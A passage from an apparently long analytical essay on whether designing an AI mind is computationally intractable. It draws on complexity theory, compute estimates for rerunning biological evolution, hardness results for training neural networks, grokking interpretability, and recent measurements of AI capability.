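At this size the new bound is worse than the old record, even with an unrealistically small constant. A 2^√n method would be a huge advance, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that none exists for 3-SAT in general. Even that method would be hopeless here, because it would take far more steps than the number of creatures that have ever lived, which is estimated to have at most 45 digits. The function in the last row, 2^(fourth root of n), also grows faster than any polynomial, but its value here has only 29 digits. So even a proof that finding a mind takes more than polynomial time would not show whether evolution, or a large computer, could do it.

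Structure could reduce the work far more. If each block of 20 bits could be tested separately, as in the guessing game, finding the whole program would take about 4 × 10^12 trials, or seven weeks at a million a second. A mind probably doesn't divide so neatly, and each test might take a long time. But CDCL solvers find enough structure to exploit in chips, which don't divide neatly either.

### Baum's appeal to cryptography

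Baum was right to tell Loosemore that anyone who uses cryptography already relies on more than P ≠ NP, such as the difficulty of factoring the product of two random primes. Aaronson explains that modern ciphers need pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no fast algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Such generators can exist only if P ≠ NP, so anyone who trusts their bank's encryption is also assuming P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs to every NP-hard problem, but this doesn't show that designing a mind is one of those inputs.

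Cryptographers have to choose their inputs carefully. The product of two primes is easy to factor if the primes are close together. For example, the next square number after 10,403 is 10,404, which is 102². The difference is 1, which is also a square, so the factors are 102 − 1 and 102 + 1, or 101 and 103. The same method works on numbers hundreds of digits long if their prime factors are close enough, so software that generates keys has to avoid such pairs.

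Basing a cipher on an NP-hard problem doesn't by itself make it safe. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on subset sum. The recipient's secret was a list in which each number was larger than all the earlier ones combined, such as 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30, which makes subset sum easy to solve. The public key was a scrambled version of the list that looked like a hard case. Within a few years Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the scrambling in the basic version of the cipher. His attack worked because the scrambled lists had hidden structure, even though subset sum is NP-hard in general.

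Factoring also shows how much practical difficulty depends on actual numbers. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and Aaronson says the best known method takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps for an n-digit number, which is far below exponential. Yet by the usual estimates, an ordinary computer would need something like 2^112 steps, or 5 × 10^33, to factor the 617-digit numbers common in online security. Cryptographers can call this out of reach because they know the size of the number and the speed of the best published attack, whereas Baum had no growth rate for his search.

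Ciphers can also be trusted even if most practical problems are easy. In 2022 Fortnow argued that computing was heading for what he called Optiland, where people get nearly all the benefits of P = NP and cryptography still works. Fortnow and Gasarch count AI's recent success at finding mathematical proofs as another step in that direction. Baum offered no evidence that designing a mind is hard on average for the kinds of minds and worlds that matter, which he would have needed to class it with breaking ciphers.

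## Biological evolution as a search that succeeded

Nobody knows the growth rate of the search for a mind, but evolution completed one such search when it produced human intelligence without a designer. Both sides of the dispute cite this as evidence. Baum took the enormous number of creatures that have lived as a sign of how much searching is needed. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec argued instead that if a process without foresight could produce intelligence, engineers with foresight should manage it before long, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

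Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the hopeful argument from evolution. The first is that evolution's success shows the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution. This second version depends on how much computation evolution used, which we can estimate roughly.

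### Counting the computation in animal brains

The usual method is to work out what it would cost to simulate every nervous system that has ever existed. Shulman and Bostrom reason that most of the cost of artificial evolution would come from testing the candidates, because each simulated brain has to develop, learn and act before anyone can tell how good it is. Their estimate has three parts:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25.
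2. Nervous systems have existed for a little under a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds.
3. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic electrical one. More detailed models cost up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, while models that treat groups of neurons together cost as little as a thousandth of the simple one.

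Multiplying these gives between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom report the speed a computer would need to finish in a year, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The top of that range follows from their steps, but the bottom should be about 10^34.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used evolution as one of six ways to estimate the computation needed for AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm with about 7,500 synapses, and performed about 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10^21 such animals alive at a time, this comes to 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds. Today's human brains would add nearly as much per second as the worms, but people have been numerous for too short a time to change the total.

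The largest training runs of 2026 probably used around 10^27 FLOP, or a few times that. This is about a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's total, or a few minutes of evolution. She made a similar comparison in 2020 with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than a second of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Training is evidently far more efficient, at least for tasks like this. But AlphaStar first learned from games between people, and language models learn from human writing, so both started with some of the results of evolution.

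### The cost of a world

Both estimates leave out the animals' environment. Evolution took place in an existing physical world, but a programmer would have to simulate one. Sempere (2022) argued in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* that 10^41 FLOP could therefore be too low to be an upper bound.

A commenter replied that simulating the environment could use 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second without noticeably changing the total. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each ten-metre square would get almost 10^12 FLOP per second, about as much as a good graphics card provides. That would be enough for fairly detailed physics, though Sempere pointed out that simulating things as they crossed from one square to the next would be awkward. The commenter also calculated that the total would rise by a factor of about ten million if simulating the environment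 in enough detail for every worm took a modest graphics card per worm.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects further estimates. One blogger proposed simulating the atoms of ten billion people, then multiplying the computation by a million to cover everything else. The forecaster Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit, then allowed for waste. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the energy efficiency of the human body and got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. This looks too low. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, as Cotra's figures imply, a billion years of sunlight could power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, so Ahuja and Schmidt must have assumed that very little of the energy went into computation.

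| What the estimate counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's worms | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's neurons, cheapest model | 3 × 10^41 |
| The same neurons, simple model | 3 × 10^44 |
| The same neurons, realistic electrical model | 4 × 10^47 |
| The same neurons, most detailed model | 4 × 10^51 |
| Erdil's estimate from sunlight | 10^45 |
| A graphics card for every worm | 10^48 |
| Every atom | 10^60 |

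The level of detail in the simulation affects the total computation much more than the number of animals or the length of time. How closely a programmer must imitate neurons changes the total by ten orders of magnitude, and how closely they must imitate the world could change it by nearly twenty. Both requirements depend on what artificial evolution would need to work, rather than on facts about biological evolution, and nobody has tested this on anything like this scale.

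### Why rerunning evolution could be cheaper

Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, and greater intelligence often didn't. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much selection acted on other traits, such as defences against parasites. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring because nothing recorded their earlier failures. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, arrange the tests in order of difficulty, and run the computers on electricity instead of evolving the chemistry of living cells.

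Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to choose between these figures. The largest saving can't apply to Cotra's total, because it would leave only 10^16 FLOP. One graphics card can do that in a couple of minutes, so if it were enough, somebody would probably have evolved a mind by accident already.

Cotra points out that the size of animal populations depended on food and space, not on what would make the search efficient. Simulating a million worms instead of 10^21 would bring her total down to 10^26 FLOP, less than a large training run, if the search took the same number of generations. But a smaller population produces fewer mutations in each generation and could wait far longer for a rare useful one, so we can't assume the total would fall that far.

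The amount of computation needed also depends on where the search starts. Fewer than ten million people were alive at any time before farming. Even if that many human-sized brains had existed ever since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, six million years ago, they would have performed about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. On Cotra's figures, brains on the human line account for only about a fifty-thousandth of the total. A programmer who already had software comparable to an ape's brain might need to repeat only that part, but 2 × 10^36 FLOP is still about two billion times as much as a training run of 10^27 FLOP.

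### Whether the Earth was lucky

All these figures describe one planet on which the search succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead all the way from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life eventually produce it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that human intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In either case, every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Because of this observation selection effect, we may be able to infer little from our existence about how much computation a second attempt would need.

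Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people created. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only one per cent after tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. If you also accept the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

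The self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it were hard. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this is a lot to conclude from almost no evidence. The same reasoning would make us certain that infinitely many people like us exist, provided we initially gave that any chance above zero. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved doesn't tell us whether intelligence evolves easily, so we need evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

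Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is evidence of this kind. Observers can exist only if intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but it need not have evolved in any other lineage. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a small worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The lineage that led to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

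These cases suggest that evolving a fairly clever animal from an early nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. They don't show how hard it was to evolve a nervous system, because the common ancestor already had one. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious feature that made later intelligence possible, just as animals with very different eyes share genes for building them. The cases also don't show that a crow's kind of intelligence could develop into ours. No other living species has reached the human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

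### Hard steps and open windows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is rare, based on when humans appeared. We appeared about halfway through the sun's ten-billion-year life. If evolution typically needed far less time than the sun's lifetime to produce intelligence, we should have appeared much earlier, and Carter saw no reason for the two times to be similar. He concluded that evolution typically needs far longer, and that we live on one of the few planets where it produced intelligence unusually early. The delay would come from a few "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than the planet stays habitable.

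The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the consequences with locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. For those people, the three hardest locks each take roughly a quarter of an hour, because anyone who spent longer on one usually ran out of time. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take them about that long. The time left at the end is usually about as long too, so a long remainder means there can't have been many hard locks.

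The chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to t^n. If the Earth stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared after 4.4 billion, the chance of finishing this early, given that intelligence evolved at all, is 0.8^n. That is 21 per cent for seven steps but about one in five billion for a hundred. Luck could therefore have helped with a few hard steps, but not with hundreds of small improvements to the brain. Shulman and Bostrom add that the model implies with high confidence that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees.

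*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of multicellular animals and of *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as the model predicts. But the paper offers another explanation for the timing, which is that the early Earth may have been unsuitable for complex cells, animals and people, and each may have evolved without needing much luck once the environment allowed it. A step that seems to have happened only once is not necessarily improbable either, because other lineages may have taken it and died out.

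Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains much of the history reasonably well. With only one planet to study, the timing alone is unlikely to show which view is right.

Even if Carter was right, the effect on AI could be small. The first four candidate steps produced cells and bodies, which software doesn't need. A programmer also wouldn't have to simulate every planet where evolution failed, but could run one simulation for longer. With six hard steps, running it ten times as long makes success about a million times as likely, so if only one planet in 10^20 succeeds, a run a few thousand times as long should be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. Erdil expected the last hard step to have come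 about 300 million years ago, so the correction could be zero if the abilities that matter all evolved in the last ten million years.

### An easy module and a hard one

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, which a LessWrong user called Squark posted in the mid-2010s, places one of these lucky steps in the evolution of the human mind. The essay supposes that human intelligence has an easy module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a hard one, which it can't. In this account, our ape-like ancestors had an early version of the easy module and a crude substitute for the hard one. Then the hard module appeared by sheer luck, and selection quickly adapted the easy module to work with it. Because designers can't count on such luck, the essay concludes that they would have to study the brain, copy the hard module and write a better easy module around it, which it predicts would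 take a huge government project.

The case for a hard module rests mostly on analogies. One is to Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting data by trying every program that could have produced them. Even if each program is limited to T steps, this takes roughly T × 2^T steps, though a machine that solved NP-complete problems quickly could do it efficiently under certain assumptions. The essay suggests that human pattern-finding is similar. A commenter replied that machine learning produces very accurate models of data without any such search.

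Another problem with the essay's conjecture that AGI programs have high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity is that running time enters this measure only as a logarithm, which is just 136 bits even for 10^41 operations. A commenter complained that the time taken by a search therefore almost disappears from the total. The measure does indicate how long a blind search through all possible instructions would take, which is roughly 2 raised to the number of bits, so such a search can't feasibly find anything above about 150 bits. But people have written several operating systems, which are presumably far above 150 bits too, because programmers don't search blindly.

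Other commenters questioned where the hard step was. The intelligence of dolphins, octopuses and birds makes it unlikely that the step came before the apes. One commenter argued that it was also unlikely to have come after them, since computers could already beat people at chess but couldn't see or move as well as a wolf. Squark replied that the existence of a hard step was more certain than its position. Another commenter observed that every healthy child grows a working brain from a few tens of thousands of genes. Even if that process first arose by chance, it now works reliably and people can study it, which supports the essay's advice to copy the brain.

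Squark gave proving mathematical theorems as an example of the creativity that specialised AI lacked. AI has since refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, without anyone first extracting a module from a brain. Training on human writing may partly copy the hard module indirectly, as a defender could argue, but then copying it is much easier than the essay supposed.

### What selection can reach in polynomial time

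Whether small improvements lead to a given design is partly a mathematical question. Leslie Valiant, one of the founders of learning theory, proposed a way to study it in a paper published in 2009. In his model, an organism follows a rule for responding to its surroundings, and some ideal rule would give the best response every time. Evolution proceeds as follows:

1. Mutation produces a limited number of variants of the current rule.
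2. Each variant gets a score for how often it agrees with the ideal rule over a limited number of experiences.
3. If some variants score clearly better than the current rule, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that scores about the same does.

A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any rule in the class using a polynomial number of generations, variants and experiences.

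Suppose an animal should make an enzyme only when chemicals A, B and C are all present. Each chemical in its surroundings is present half the time, independently of the others. An animal that always makes the enzyme is right 12.5 per cent of the time. If a mutation makes it wait for A, it is right 62.5 per cent of the time, and if it waits for both A and B, 87.5 per cent. Adding C makes it right every time. An animal that waits for A, B and the irrelevant chemical D is also right 87.5 per cent of the time, and replacing D with C corrects the mistake. Valiant proved that rules of this type are evolvable under these conditions.

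Now suppose the animal should make the enzyme when an odd number of A, B and C are present. A rule that checks the wrong set of chemicals, such as only A and B, is right exactly half the time. Since all wrong sets score the same, selection can't favor one over another until the right set turns up by chance, and Valiant showed that rules of this type are not evolvable. Yet a computer with a list of examples can find the right set quickly by solving equations, as it can in Hirahara's hard cases when long programs are allowed. A programmer can look at each example, while selection acts only on the total score. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes are exactly those that can be learned using only estimates of how well guesses agree with the right answers overall.

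So some problems that are impractical for evolution are easy for engineers, which supports the first version of the hopeful argument. The theory also suggests that the brain's inherited organisation evolved through changes that mostly helped or did no harm, unless our ancestors were very lucky. The theory doesn't show that human intelligence belongs to an evolvable class, because nobody has written down the ideal rule for a brain. Nor does it limit what an evolved brain can learn. People can learn the algebra that solves the odd-number problem, even though selection could not have built the answer into them.

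Like the Ingenia theorem, the theory is also about whole classes of rules. A class with only one rule is trivially evolvable, because the definition lets the theorist choose the possible mutations, including one that produces that rule directly. To say how hard it was for evolution to reach the human brain, a biologist would need to know which mutations were actually available and how much each one helped.

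## Large neural networks: short designed code and heavily computed weights

When engineers train a neural network, they search for good values for its weights, the adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. Companies now routinely train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Yet Blum and Rivest proved in 1988, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, that training a network of three nodes is NP-complete. The theorem is correct, so it must concern a different problem from the one engineers solve in practice.

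### What the three-node theorem covers

Each node in Blum and Rivest's network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. Two nodes take the same n inputs, each 0 or 1, and the third combines their outputs. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right output on every example in a list.

The proof turns a puzzle into training examples. Suppose a teacher must divide children between two rooms so that no clique ends up entirely in one room. Ann and Ben form one clique, and Ben and Cal form another. The network has one input for each child, and the examples are:

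- nobody present: yes
- one child present alone (an example for each child): no
- all members of a clique present and nobody else (an example for each clique): yes

Suppose the third node outputs yes exactly when both of the others do. Then at least one of those two must reject each child alone. The teacher can assign one room to each of the two nodes and send every child to the room of a node that rejects them. If a node rejected Ann alone and Ben alone, it would also reject the pair, because each child pushes the node's total below the threshold and the effects add up. But the correct output for the pair is yes, so no node can reject both children. Weights that fit all the examples therefore never put a whole clique in one room. Here they put Ben in one room and the other two children in the second. Six more examples, with three extra inputs, rule out other ways for the third node to combine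 the outputs. With many children and cliques, the puzzle is NP-complete, so the training problem is too.

The theorem is about fitting the hardest possible examples exactly with a network of fixed size. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), even training a single neuron is NP-hard if it is a ReLU, a common type that outputs its total when that is positive and zero otherwise. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the fewest neurons that can do a given job is also NP-hard. That problem resembles Baum's task of finding a compact program, but engineers rarely look for the smallest network that works.

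### Why ordinary training escapes

Enlarging a network can make a hard fitting problem easy. Blum and Rivest considered a version in which the third node answers yes when exactly one of the others does. Training it is NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single node that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any yes-or-no examples that this network can. The standard method of linear programming finds suitable weights for that node in polynomial time. With 1,000 inputs, the node receives 499,500 products.

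With still more nodes, the designer can set the weights without a search. One hidden node for each yes example is enough, since a node can be weighted to recognise exactly one pattern of zeros and ones. The result is a lookup table, which would be useless on new cases. Spare weights therefore explain why large networks fit their examples easily, but not why they generalise.

Engineers also settle for an approximate fit, but in the worst case even that is hard to find. Stephen Judd proved that getting two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete for networks and examples chosen to be difficult. The rest of the explanation must come from the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that real data may have structure that the hard cases lack. Similar inputs tend to have similar answers, a few features often matter more than the rest, and complicated things consist of simpler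 ones. This is plausible, and it fits the experience with 3-SAT, where solvers do well on chips and badly on random formulas. But nobody has proved from measured properties of human text that training on it will succeed.

### Functions that gradient descent fails to learn

The clearest failures are on parity, the kind of rule in Hirahara's hard cases. The answer depends on whether a hidden set of positions in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment with a hidden layer ten times as wide as the input, more than enough to represent any such rule. Training went worse as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than chance after a reasonable time.

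The gradient contains almost no information about the hidden set because, as with evolution, all wrong sets score the same. There are 2^n possible sets for n bits, and the part of the gradient that depends on which one is correct is typically about 2^(n/2) times smaller than the whole. That factor is about 33,000 for 30 bits and 10^15 for 100, so this part is easily lost in rounding errors and the randomness of the examples.

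A network can be hard to train even when a downhill route leads to the answer. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a type of network that has no bad local minima when learning the parity of n bits. From some starting points, however, only effects of order n/2 or higher in the step size reduce the loss, and a gradient measures only first-order effects. For 40 bits, an effect of order 20 means that a step of 0.1 changes the loss by about 10^-20.

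The standard method fails even when the rule is known in advance. Older theorems left open the possibility that each training method based on gradient descent fails only on some particular parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a slightly noisy form of gradient descent fails on every parity above a minimal size. However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent on small batches of examples can learn parities in polynomial time if somebody designs the initial network and its starting weights carefully enough, which is much of the work but doesn't require knowing which parity the network will be trained on.

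People can also help by supplying intermediate answers. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) breaks a large parity into a tree of parities of two values each. If the hidden set has 16 of 100 positions, there are about 10^18 possible sets. But if the examples also include the results of the 15 two-value steps, a learner can find each step by testing pairs, needing fewer than 100,000 tests in total. A mathematics textbook that shows its working gives a language model this kind of help.

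Some failures would affect any learning method, not only gradient descent. An intersection of halfspaces is a rule that outputs yes when all of several threshold nodes output yes. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient method can learn to predict such rules in general once the number of nodes grows as any fixed power of the number of inputs, however small. This holds whatever form of program the learner uses. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* adds that other cryptographic rules remain hard even for a learner that can choose which inputs to ask about.

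Training on text has similar limits. The best prediction of what follows a cryptographic hash might be the input that produced it, but *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that gradient descent probably wouldn't find a way to compute that input at any scale. People can't do it in their heads either, so these failures aren't evidence against human-level AI. A trained model, like a person, can also solve parity by algebra.

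### What people write and what computation finds

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a convenient example because the company published its size. Its designers supplied four main things:

1. The architecture is a transformer, a stack of 96 similar layers. In each, an attention step moves information between positions in the text and a small network then processes each position separately.
2. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. It depends on the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Raising that probability from 25 to 50 per cent saves one bit.
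3. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights in response to the gradient.
4. The data were about 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages that OpenAI had filtered for quality. Wikipedia went through training more than three times.

The code for the first three is short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program that trains small models of the same design, has about 600 lines, though it relies on a large software library. Companies need far more code to keep thousands of processors working together, but most of it concerns speed and reliability. By contrast, GPT-3's 175 billion weights, all found by training, take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each, about 35,000 times Baum's estimate for the useful part of the genome.

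This search tried very few candidates. OpenAI updated GPT-3's weights roughly 100,000 times, so training tried about that many settings of the weights out of 2^2,800,000,000,000 possible ones. Each update used a great deal of feedback, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change every weight at once. Computing the gradient takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text. Changing the weights one at a time to see the effect of each would take 175 billion runs.

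The usual estimate of training compute, in FLOP, is 6 × parameters × tokens. When the network processes a token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is two FLOP. Computing the gradient takes about four more, two to pass the error to earlier layers and two to work out how each weight contributed to it. The estimate leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with each other, which matters mainly for very long texts. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count as parameters.

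| Model | Weights used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

An Nvidia H100 processor sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second would need 25 years to train GPT-3 and about 3,000 years to train Llama. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 generally keep both numbers secret. The largest training runs are estimated to use 10^27 FLOP. That is enough to train a model that uses 1.5 trillion weights per token on about 110 trillion tokens, and it would take one H100 about 80,000 years.

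After training a model to predict text, companies now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. The six-times rule does not include the computation used to generate those attempts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

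### An algorithm that nobody wrote

Weights can contain an algorithm that the designers never had in mind. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through them 40,000 times. The network had roughly 226,000 weights, so by the six-times rule training took about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 could do in a few seconds at the speed above.

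The network first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked backwards from the weights and found this method:

1. Place each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock with 113 hours. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, for some whole number k, and the network represents it by its sine and cosine.
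2. Add the two angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
3. Give each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This is highest when c is correct.
4. Do the same for several values of k and add the scores.

The fourth step separates the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer to 100 + 50 (37) scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

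The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. Replacing the network's scores with the ones in step 3, suitably weighted, cut its error on unseen pairs to about a fifth of its previous level. The trigonometric method had grown gradually before the jump, which came as weight decay, a rule that continually shrinks weights toward zero, removed the memorised answers. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or some similar pressure, so the people who set up the training had supplied something essential without knowing what algorithm would result.

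Later researchers found more than one solution. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two, called the Clock and the Pizza, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the solutions share an abstract algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations. The variety of solutions supports one claim of the emergence view, that many detailed arrangements can do the same job, so a search doesn't have to find a particular one.

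People could have built this network by hand. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives formulas for weights that solve the task in a simple network, and a programmer can write the calculation in one line. The experiment matters because gradient descent found a general method from examples without anyone specifying it. It doesn't show that the algorithms inside a large language model are as simple, or that anyone could write them down.

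### What these systems could do by late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

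The trend is more certain than the exact horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

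Models do less well when their answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The newest models were close, however. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

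There is also a gap in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated time horizons from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, 33 to 41 times shorter than METR's trend would suggest.

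Training has produced software that does much of the intellectual work people do, including some that very few people can do, such as finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. It has not yet produced software that does the full range of that work reliably. Progress has been fastest where designers can supply a quick and accurate test, as one would expect from a search that depends on feedback.

### How each side can claim the case

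Baum was right that people would not write the program of a mind line by line. Nobody could have written GPT-3's weights by hand. Much as he proposed, people provide examples and tests, and a computer finds the code. But in his proposal, designers would name the concepts and have a separate module built for each, whereas language models form their own concepts.

Baum's claim about compactness has held up less well. GPT-3's training text is roughly 10 trillion bits at four characters per token, so the weights are more than a quarter as long as the text they were meant to account for. Llama's weights are only about an eightieth as long as its training text, but Meta did not look for the shortest program that would work. As with the bank's lending rule, allowing a longer answer made it practical to carry out a search that is intractable in theory. Baum could answer that the models' remaining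 weaknesses come from a lack of compactness. To support that, he would need to show that more compact models do better on unfamiliar tasks when their training is otherwise the same.

Supporters of emergence can point to the few hundred lines of code, in which the designers fixed an architecture, a loss and a learning rule. The detailed organisation formed by itself. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that even Yudkowsky had expected builders to need some understanding of the underlying mental algorithms, but gradient descent on a regular network found at least weak versions of them while learning to predict text.

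But the short code worked only with enormous amounts of computation and human writing. Hillis had hoped to seed an artificial substrate with about a billion bits of human knowledge, and GPT-3 received about 10,000 times as much. That text contains the results of other searches, by people and by evolution, including worked solutions that break hard problems into easy steps, and a count of training FLOP does not include this contribution.

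Human text probably contributed more to some tasks than to others. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and Nanda and colleagues cite work showing that it found many human chess concepts and reinvented human opening theory within 60,000 training steps. AlphaZero could do without human examples because the rules of chess supplied a perfect test of success. No such test exists for writing a sensible essay or choosing a research question, and human text is still the main thing that makes the search feasible for those tasks.

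## Programs that search for better AI algorithms

When engineers train a language model, computation finds the weights, but people choose the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. Researchers have tried to have computers search for these too. A successful search would weaken Baum's case against human designers, since people would no longer have to work out the learning software. But the search could still take a lot of computation, and people might have to supply a great deal before it could start.

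### Arranging the layers of a network

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to design others. The first network, called the controller, wrote a description of an image classifier one layer at a time. A computer built and trained the classifier, then measured its accuracy on pictures not used in training. Reinforcement learning used this accuracy as the reward, making the controller more likely to write descriptions like those that had produced accurate classifiers.

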